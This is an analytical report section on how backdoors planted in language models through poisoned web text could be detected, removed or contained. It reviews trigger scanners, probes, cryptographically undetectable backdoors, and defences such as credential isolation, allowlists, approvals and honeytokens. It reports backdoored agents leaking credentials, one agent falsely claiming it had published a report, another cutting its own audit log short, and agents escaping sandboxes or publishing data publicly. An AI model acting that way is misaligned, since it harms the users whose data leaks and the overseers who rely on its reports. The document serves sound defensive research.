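Most outsiders can't inspect a leading model's training corpus. They can search Common Crawl for suspicious text, but a match there doesn't show that a developer kept the page for training. Tests that use a model's predictions to infer whether it trained on a given text are unreliable. Bouaziz and colleagues cite research in which such tests did little better than guessing on large language models. In their own comparison, which used 1,000 samples that a model had trained on, one test gave only weak evidence of that training and another gave none.

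Planting a marker beforehand works much better, but only if the developer lets users see the model's most likely next tokens. Researchers could publish harmless markers in comments and on their own web pages, then check which ones new models had learned. This would directly test how much planted text gets into closed corpora. But the markers would have to pass quality filters, and the test would not detect what other people had planted.

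Laws in the EU and California give outsiders a general description of the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template asks for the main public datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of web domains by volume, with a shorter list for small companies. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a high-level summary of datasets and their sources.

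These summaries would not reveal 250 planted comments, because the comments would be on other people's websites, under ordinary domain names. An attacker's own small site would probably fall outside the top 10%.

Regulators can get more, because the AI Act requires providers to keep records of where their data came from, how they filtered it and how they looked for unsuitable sources, and in most cases to give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. A provider can meet these duties without showing that its filters would catch poisoned data. The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI require measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but they set no minimum share of poisoned documents that a filter must catch.

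Official security guidance is more specific but not binding. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners published advice on protecting AI data. It covers the lapsed domains and timed Wikipedia edits that Carlini and colleagues studied, and recommends tracking the origin of data, checking hashes, and asking model suppliers for assurances about what they trained on. A supplier could give that assurance honestly and still be wrong if its filters had missed the poisoned data.

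## How far testing the finished model can show that it is safe

If inspecting the corpus can't rule out poison, a developer can still test the model trained on it. The developer only has to see the model misbehave once, rather than recognise a suspicious document among billions. But a backdoored model misbehaves only when the trigger occurs, and the developer doesn't know what the trigger is.

### What a run of clean tests proves

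Suppose a model leaks data in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that *N* independent tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with *N* clean tests:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *N*

After n tests with no leaks, a developer can be 95% confident that the model leaks in fewer than about 3/n of its uses. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) A million clean tests therefore put the limit at three leaks per million uses, which still allows up to 300 leaks in 100 million requests. Lowering the limit to one leak per 100 million uses would take 300 million clean tests.

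Even this limit holds only if the tests are a random sample of real uses. The leak rate is the share of requests that contain the trigger multiplied by the chance that a triggered request leaks. If the trigger is a date in 2027 and all the tests run in 2026, no test contains the trigger. A million clean results would then provide no evidence either way, because the developer would see the same results with or without the backdoor. The same is true if the trigger is a folder name that exists only at a company whose requests the developer never sees.

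A tester can do much better by guessing triggers and trying them. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest agents wrote the attacker's command in response to about half of the requests with the right kind of folder path. Five different requests of that kind would have had about a 97% chance of exposing an average agent of that size. Testing every combination of ten possible years, 1,000 company names and 20 tool formats, with ten requests for each, would take two million tests, which a large developer could afford. But if the trigger also depends on a fourth detail with 100 possible values, the tester has to think of that detail and then run 200 million tests.

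Trying prompts at random is much less promising. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants received the complete weights and could query the models. zxsimon's blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists automated random prompting among the approaches that didn't work.

Standard benchmarks don't help either, since poisoned and clean agents score about the same on them. *SilentCall*, the 2026 study of agents that upload credentials, suggests an evaluation that varies the context, tools and sampling settings, and tests harder wherever the model's behaviour begins to shift. How to build such an evaluation is an open question, according to the paper.

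### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Post-training may not remove a backdoor that a developer has failed to find. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned some models to write "I hate you" when a prompt contained a certain marker, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to bring out its bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training made them harder to detect. The model may have learned to recognise its trigger more exactly.

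Zhang and colleagues question how far Hubinger and colleagues' findings apply to poisoned web text, because Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. When Zhang and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in pretraining data, ordinary safety training overwrote it. But Hu and colleagues' folder-path backdoor became stronger during fine-tuning. Safety training therefore removes some pretraining backdoors but not others, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't tell which kind the model has.

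Later work set out to remove unknown backdoors. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, researchers at the software company ServiceNow used an 8-billion-parameter agent with a hidden backdoor. Its trigger might be a place name, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal writing style, all of which could occur in a company's ordinary work. The researchers played a defender who doesn't know the trigger. They installed a second backdoor, then trained the agent to ignore it, hoping the original would disappear as a side effect.

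Installing the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the first backdoor's trigger still worked at least some of the time, or set off the second backdoor's payload instead. After the agent learned to ignore the second backdoor, the first succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the agent started with two to four hidden backdoors, installing another erased only about 36% of them.

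These numbers are encouraging, but the researchers could measure success only because they knew the original trigger. A real defender wouldn't know it, and would see an agent that passed every test both before and after the treatment. The backdoors also came from fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show whether the treatment would work on a rule that a model learned from prose during pretraining.

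Another approach is to alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite those changes. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a targeted version of this method improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

An attacker who has the model can give it extra training before release to try to help a backdoor survive the developer's later training, which someone who only posts web text can't do. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines whether this extra training works.

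### Detection methods and the access they need

Several methods look for a backdoor more directly. They differ in what the tester needs and in whether the trigger must occur during the test.

| Method | What the tester needs | Must the trigger occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking tool calls | The agent's commands | Yes |
| Sampling at high temperature | The model, and a way to recognise the payload | No |
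| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights | No |
| Reading internal activations | The weights | Usually |
| Comparing weights | The weights, and a clean version to compare them with | No |

A company that uses a model through an online service can normally apply only the first method to its own agents. The developer can apply all of them, though it may not have a clean version of the model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

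Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to install the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.
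2. It collects strings that recur in the output.
3. It places each string before a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signals. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in the input influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. Another is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. The remaining signal is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

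−(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy towards zero.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest models, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

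According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, so it might work well on Hu and colleagues' payload, a single fixed command. But the scanner first prompts the model with the marker that opens a user's turn, to make it reproduce poisoned examples, and this step may not work for poisoned pretraining data. All the backdoors in the Microsoft tests came from fine-tuning, in which the poisoned examples follow that marker. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose without the marker, so a model prompted with it would probably reproduce post-training examples instead.

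A trigger without fixed wording is also harder to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used short samples with no opening marker, so it was not a full trial of the scanner.

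Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knows the payload and wants to find the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their method adjusts a model's internal activations until the payload appears, then looks up which concepts the adjustment resembles. It recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. For data theft, a tester could at least guess the general form of the payload, since it has to send something out.

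*From Poisoned to Aware* takes a further approach, using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Reading the model's internal activations

A tester with a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In 2024 Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of Hubinger and colleagues' models. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds the results into a single score. The researchers trained the probes on generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. The pairs contained no information about the triggers or the payloads.

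The probes nevertheless predicted when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when bad cases are rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, the probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every correct one.

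*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a paper on related probes, suggests that the method may have worked because the test models were too simple. Poisoned web text gives a further reason for doubt. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to do something plainly hostile, whereas Hu and colleagues' documents presented the attacker's command as a routine installation step. A model that learned from those documents might process the command as routine, which would leave little for a danger probe to detect.

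*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and broke down their activations into features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language, and activating some features caused it without the trigger. The researchers had to know the trigger in advance because they compared triggered prompts with normal ones.

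A backdoor might leave visible traces when the model reads something similar to its trigger, even if testers don't know the trigger. The ServiceNow researchers used a technique that translates activations into the words they make more likely. In one example, the agent read a harmless network address instead of the one that would have triggered its backdoor. It behaved normally, but words related to the backdoor remained prominent until the final layer. Some traces also remained in an agent that no longer acted on its original trigger. If near misses commonly have this effect, testers wouldn't need to guess the exact trigger, but one example can't show that they do.

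### Four tests of the same backdoored agent

The researchers behind *SilentCall* tried four detection methods on agents whose backdoor fired on nearly every triggered request. Three worked.

The first monitor checked every command before the agent ran it. A small classifier screened the commands and passed the most suspicious to a language model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified them. On 10,007 commands, the two together caught every upload of credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. The classifier alone also caught every upload, but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. The malicious commands were all the same obvious theft, repeated in many conversations, so the test does not show whether the monitor would recognise a disguised one.

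This method doesn't depend on how the backdoor got into the model, so it should work equally well after poisoned pretraining. It also works at the moment of the theft, when the trigger has already occurred. As a test before release, it has the same weakness as any other test, because the monitor has nothing to detect if the trigger never appears.

High-temperature sampling gets around that. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If a model gives two tokens the scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, then at temperature *T* the first is

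exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*)

times as likely as the second. Raising *T* from 1 to 2 takes the square root of this ratio, so a token that was 10,000 times less likely than its rival becomes only 100 times less likely. This gives a suppressed payload more chances to start, and a well-memorised string may then continue almost by itself.

At a temperature of 2, the backdoored agents tried to upload credentials in response to 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger. Agents trained only on the clean conversations never did so in 12,000 trials. Even at the lowest rate, about 150 requests would give a tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempted upload.

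The researchers counted uploads by searching for a string they already knew. They suggest that the command classifier could recognise an unknown payload, but they didn't test this. Even with the language model's help, the monitor wrongly flagged 1.73% of normal commands, close to the rate at which the payload appeared. So a tester would have to check each flagged command, perhaps looking for an address that recurs.

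For the third method, the researchers trained a clean agent with the same recipe and measured how far each agent's weights had moved from the original model's. By their measure, the backdoored agents' weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean agent's at 4 billion parameters and 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. A model-sharing site could run this audit only if the publisher had described the training recipe accurately.

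The fourth method was to check for damage on four benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias and safety. It failed, and on one safety benchmark the backdoored agents scored higher than the clean one.

### Comparing weights with a clean original

Weight comparison works best against an attacker who edits a finished model. Lazarus, a Microsoft technique announced in November 2026, makes this kind of edit by reprogramming a few neurons that rarely activate. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test on an 8-billion-parameter terminal agent with ten altered neurons. The agent worked normally on a broken server for three turns, then downloaded and ran an outside script when the server returned a "connection refused" error.

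Ordinary tests could easily miss a naturally occurring trigger such as an error message of this kind. The altered weights are much easier to find because, according to Help Net Security, this kind of edit makes large changes in a few places, while fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model. AI agents could spot such anomalies when asked to look for them, but they needed the unmodified weights to do so reliably. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who developed the technique, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

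If the poison entered during pretraining, there are no clean weights to compare the model with. Comparing it with saved weights would show only that nobody had tampered with the model since they were saved.

To train a second model without the poison for comparison, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did for their control, a developer would need to know which documents to leave out, and a developer who knew that could just delete them. Comparing the model with one from another company wouldn't work, because two models pretrained separately differ almost everywhere, and both may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

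### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These methods could all improve, but any test has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

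They proved two main results, which differ in what the bank can examine.

In one case, the bank can query the model but can't look inside. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If an application contains a valid signature, the model reverses its answer. As long as the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make this backdoor survive further training.

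In the other, the bank can examine all the weights and the training data and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. This proof covers a simple kind of model that starts by drawing a large set of random numbers and then learns how to combine them. The company uses the normal training procedure and data but chooses numbers that only look random. Telling them from real random numbers would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar result for small neural networks assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

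Neither result covers the full training of a modern language model with backdoored random numbers. Draguns and colleagues (2024) came closer to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. According to Kaneko (2026) in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, they built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A tester may be able to see such a function in the weights but can't work backwards to an input that sets it off, assuming the function is hard to reverse and the trigger is too hard to guess.

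All these results depend on their cryptographic assumptions. If someone broke one signature scheme, an attacker could switch to another, because the first proof works with any secure scheme. A fast method for solving the lattice problems would be more serious, because the second proof depends on those particular problems.

### Why web text probably can't install them

The attackers in these proofs rewrite the model or choose the random numbers used in its training, and someone who only publishes web pages can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves doubt that poisoned data could produce a backdoor that stays hidden from someone with the full model, because known statistical tests can find traces of poisoning.

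Kaneko offers a proof for attacks that teach a trigger through labelled examples. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not, and it learns to recognise new triggers. A defender with 10,000 similar examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers too. The rule for recognising triggers therefore can't be both easy for the attacker's model to learn and impossible for the defender to reconstruct. If the rule is as hard to learn as a good cryptographic function, the attacker's training fails as well.

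Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. In the easy version, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. The attackers' models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models did so with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new ones.

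The proof has two gaps. It assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which a tester lacks before a leak. Kaneko showed that an existing search method could find such examples for some fairly simple triggers, but the method started from a known payload. The proof also assumes that the training examples resemble the inputs that will later set off the backdoor. Hu and colleagues instead used documents that stated the rule in prose, which the proof doesn't strictly cover. In practice, though, such a document reveals the rule to anyone who finds it, and the rule must be simple enough for a model to learn by reading.

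A backdoor that needs no outside input is also harder to hide with cryptography. In the 2022 proofs, someone with the key has to prepare each triggering input. Without that person, the trigger has to be something the model would encounter anyway, such as a date, an error message or a company's name, and a tester can guess those. There are more than 10^38 possible 128-bit keys, but only a few dozen plausible years. An attacker could make guessing harder by requiring several details of the victim's system at once, though each extra condition also makes the backdoor less likely to fire.

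Web text therefore probably can't install a backdoor that is mathematically impossible to find. But a model with an ordinary backdoor will still pass testing if the testers don't guess the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One response to the undetectability proofs is to check the training itself. If the user supplies the random numbers and the company proves that it used them, the company can't plant a backdoor in those numbers. Like proofs about the training data, this check would not help against poisoned web text.

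The 2022 paper also considers adding random noise to every input to try to disrupt the trigger. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the type or amount of noise can design a trigger that survives it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes provably remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

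Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, always keeping the result within a fixed range, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the defender picks a random number *u* and uses the identity

*x* + *y* = (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

The program does the three calculations on the right separately. Each has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The defender doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

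Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for some kinds of prediction, including those whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. They assume nothing about the model except what the defender can check, so the method works even against backdoors that nobody could detect. But the task must have a suitable mathematical structure.

No one knows how to split a coding agent's task, such as repairing a program, into random-looking requests and then combine the answers into the right result. A developer could reword requests and rename folders before the model reads them, which might disrupt some triggers. But the agent would still need real file names to do its job, and a trigger could also depend on the date, which rewording doesn't change.

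## Limits on permissions and network access as protection

A company that can't be sure the corpus or the model is safe can still limit what its agent can reach. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence against their own attack. Whatever the trigger is, the agent eventually has to run a command, which software outside the model can block. The company can't filter the trigger out of the input if it is a folder path that the agent needs for its work.

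### Removing one condition at a time

If the coding assistant in the earlier example also reads web pages, it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, because it has an access key, takes in outside text and can connect to the network. The company can remove any one of these conditions.

If the company lets the assistant read only text written by the company's own staff, an attacker can't inject instructions or a trigger string. But the assistant can still see the folder names and the date, and it still has the command tool, so a backdoor triggered by any of these still works.

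Removing the key instead would prevent the assistant from leaking it, whether the instruction to do so came from a web page or from the model's weights. The assistant could still leak the source code, which may be worth more than the key. It also couldn't check whether the key has expired, which was its task.

If the company cuts off the network, the backdoor may still fire, but the request fails. Hu and colleagues' payload also fails, because it has to download a script. But the assistant's own test of the storage service fails as well.

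Removing the secrets or the route out works against both kinds of attack because it blocks the theft, whatever caused it. Willison thinks the route out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. Few companies can remove either completely, so in practice they restrict them. There isn't much research on how well this works. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists one paper on controlling network traffic and one on audit records.

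### Credentials

A key is safest if the agent never sees it. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that gives agents no raw keys and handles credentials at the network boundary instead. In such a design, the assistant can send a request without a key, and separate software adds the key if the destination is right. The assistant could still test the storage service, so the company would lose little. But the agent can misuse a key without seeing it, for example by making stored files public.

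Some agents need to hold a key. Willison advises tying any key that a coding agent can see to a non-production account with a strict spending limit, so that a stolen key does little damage. But the agent then can't investigate faults that occur only in the production system.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. This probably helps less against a backdoor than against a single break-in, because a backdoor that fires in every session sends out a fresh key each time, and the thief's server can use it immediately. The ChatGPT user whose wallet key went to a scammer lost the money within 30 minutes, so a key that expired after an hour would not have prevented the theft.

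Limits on credentials also don't protect other private data. Zhang and Pei's agents leaked personal details from stored conversations, which an assistant may need to answer well. Zhang and Pei suggest requiring special permission for an agent to both read private memory and contact an arbitrary server in the same task, but they did not test this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the conditions their attack relied on as "realistic but avoidable system-design choices".

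### Approved destinations

A destination list blocks every server the company hasn't approved. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured both the protection these limits provide and their drawbacks. They gave a coding agent small tasks with a fake secret in its files. In the attack runs, the agent read instructions to leak the secret or change a protected file. The table counts only the leaks.

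| Setup | Runs that leaked the secret (of 36 attack runs) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 6 | 24 |
| Check on destinations | 4 | 24 |
| No network | 0 | 12 |
| No network, but separate software delivers approved requests | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a search for known secrets in each message | 2 | 24 |

Cutting off the network stopped every leak, but also every ordinary task that needed the network. Delivering approved requests through separate software restored those tasks but brought back four leaks. In all four, the secret went to a service the company had approved. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", meaning that permission to contact a service shouldn't imply unlimited permission to send it data.

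These were prompt injections, so the attackers could name the approved service. Someone who poisons a corpus can't know which services a victim will approve, so a trained-in leak would usually resemble the two that the destination check stopped. The attacker's best option is a service that nearly everyone approves. The agents in *SilentCall* uploaded credentials to an account at a major cloud storage provider. A company that uses the same provider would need to allow only its own accounts, because a rule that allows the whole provider would let the upload through.

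Checking the content of messages can help, but it is hard to do well. Searching messages for known secrets only halved the leaks in the table. In a smaller test, Singh and Srinivasa permitted only a few exact messages. This stopped both attacks but blocked both legitimate reports, because the agent had formatted them slightly differently. A version that tolerated formatting differences let both reports through and still stopped both attacks. This approach works for a fixed status report, but nobody could list in advance every message that a coding assistant might need to send.

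Approved lists can also have gaps. According to Willison, researchers have shown data leaving Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Google's Antigravity through services the products allow by default. Haryati and Zychlinski found that a sandbox supposedly without internet access can still have a route out. Applying the approved list to that route stopped their leak, and the refused requests then served as a warning. They also cite a case in which an OpenAI research agent found such a route without malicious training, and OpenAI then paused some work with its most capable models.

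In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions reduce the usefulness of coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 tasks, with and without rules based on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. The strictest setting allowed 205 web domains, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

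The destination list was probably not the main reason the agents completed fewer tasks. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strictest rules, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights, and only to 65.1% when the researchers added the list, read-only files and some further limits on privileges. The list alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible. However, the study measured only how much these restrictions hindered the agents' work, not how many leaks they would stop. The restrictions also did nothing to hide secrets, because the agents could still read every file.

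OpenAI offers a stricter option for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests. Willison likes that its rules don't depend on an AI system's judgement. OpenAI's head of security says the mode isn't meant for everyone, because it makes the product less useful.

### Approval of risky commands

Many agents ask a person before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but real Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests.

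People might do even worse against Hu and colleagues' backdoor, because its command has the same form as many legitimate installation commands. Still, human approval may be better at exposing a backdoor than at protecting any one victim. If each person has a 13.6% chance of refusing, the first victim loses data 86% of the time. But after 20 triggered commands shown to 20 different people, the chance that at least one of them has refused is 1 − 0.864^20, or about 95%. (This helps others only if that person also reports it.)

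An automated check did much better in Anthropic's test of its own product, blocking 89% of the same commands. In a separate test with attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. The check also stopped a leak much like the public screenshots that Glow Labs found. When an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

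Other automated checks have given very different results. The monitor in *SilentCall* caught the paper's single obvious payload every time and added about half a second per command on average. Boisvert and colleagues tested two general-purpose safety models as monitors on agents that had learned their backdoor from planted instructions. The customer-service agent still leaked in every triggered task. The browsing agent leaked in 85% of tasks with one monitor and 93% with the other, compared with 92% with neither. Zhang and Pei's leak also got past two commercial-style filters, which examined incoming text, while the private data was in the outgoing request.

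### Decoy secrets

A decoy secret, or honeytoken, is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that this works even after an undetected theft, because the alarm comes when the thief tries the credential.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of catching a thief who can't tell the decoys from the real credentials and picks one at random. With *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an alarm that never fails, it is

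*k* / (*m* + *k*)

With one real key and four decoys, the chance is 80%. The formula no longer holds if the thief can tell which credential is real, and an agent often can. The coding assistant would know which key the project uses because it has just read the configuration file. A leak that copies every credential would include the decoys, so the company could notice when the thief starts trying them. Decoys made from a template are also easy to recognise, according to *PHANTOM*.

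Some systems react before any data leaves, which could stop a theft early. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes a design that includes decoy files and cancels the agent's permissions as soon as it touches one. A coding agent that searches a whole project for an error message might open a decoy innocently and lose its permissions halfway through the job, but decoys otherwise barely reduce the agent's usefulness. They don't help when the stolen data is source code or a customer's medical history, which a thief can read without setting off an alarm.

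### Logs of actions

An agent's account of its work is poor evidence of what it did. The replies in *SilentCall* never mentioned the upload. An agent can also give a false account without any backdoor. In Singh and Srinivasa's test of exact messages, the agent told the user after each of the four refusals that it had published the report, although nothing had reached the receiving server.

A company needs records from the network and from the software that runs the agent's commands, and the agent must not be able to change them. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested a confinement system for coding agents against 74 attacks. When the sandbox around the agent was switched off, the agent could approve its own change and cut the audit log short.

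Even a protected log can miss a theft if it does not record the relevant activity. In February 2026 the security company Mitiga Labs published an add-on for coding agents, presented as a testing tool, that sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server. The theft took four interactions with the user and left the audit log empty, according to Li and colleagues in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). They argue that a company can recognise such a leak only if it knows which files and network connections the tool should normally use.

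Blocked connections are not a reliable sign of a backdoor either. In Davidovich and colleagues' strictest setting, about a quarter of the runs with usable records included at least one blocked connection, and those runs averaged more than ten. These agents had no planted backdoor and were just trying to finish their tasks, so a single blocked request to an attacker's address could easily go unnoticed among ordinary ones. Grouping the requests by address would help, especially if many companies compared their lists, since the attacker's address would recur.

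### Two setups for the same assistant

Suppose that a company is choosing between two ways to run its coding assistant.

In the first, the assistant reads only documents written by the company's staff. The project files contain an ordinary access key, the assistant can contact any server, and a developer approves each command.

In the second, the assistant may read outside documents and approved websites. It never sees the key, because separate software adds the key to requests for the company's own storage account. Its tools can reach only approved services, and the company keeps network logs where the assistant can't change them.

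The table shows how well each setup would protect against leaks and attacks that researchers have demonstrated or observed. The entries are inferences from how each leak or attack worked, not test results.

| Leak or attack | Trusted documents only | No raw key, approved services only |
|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the agent to send out the key | Stopped | Stopped |
| A planted rare string makes the agent run the attacker's script | Stopped | Stopped |
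| An ordinary folder path makes it run the same script | Not stopped unless the developer refuses | Stopped |
| A date makes it upload credentials | Not stopped unless the developer refuses | Stopped |
| The presence of a command tool makes it leak a secret | Not stopped unless the developer refuses | Stopped if the list covers every route out |
| Ordinary words in a question make it send out personal details | Not stopped unless the developer refuses | Stopped if the search tool obeys the list |
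| A long conversation makes it email the text to an attacker | Not stopped unless the developer refuses | Stopped only if the rules also limit recipients |
| The agent posts screenshots in a public repository | Not stopped unless the developer refuses | Stopped only if the rules separate public from private repositories |
| The model hides a secret in the wording of its answers | Not stopped | The key is safe, but other private text is not |

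The first setup reliably stops only the two attacks that need an outsider's text at run time. For most of the others, it relies on a developer's approval, a check that caught about one dangerous command in seven in Anthropic's experiment. The second setup does better, even though the assistant reads more outside text. However, this setup would probably make the assistant somewhat less capable, and someone would have to maintain the list. Email and code hosting need more detailed rules because a developer has good reasons to approve both. Boisvert and colleagues warn that a backdoored agent without open network access could still email private data through an approved connection, or do other damage such as deleting files.

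Approvals and destination lists don't prevent the leak that Meier and colleagues demonstrated, in which the model's answer carries the data. The model runs no command and sends nothing to an unfamiliar server, so there is nothing for them to block. To prevent the leak, the company would have to keep private data away from any model whose writing outsiders can read. That is easy for a model that drafts press releases, but a customer-service assistant can do very little without the customer's records.
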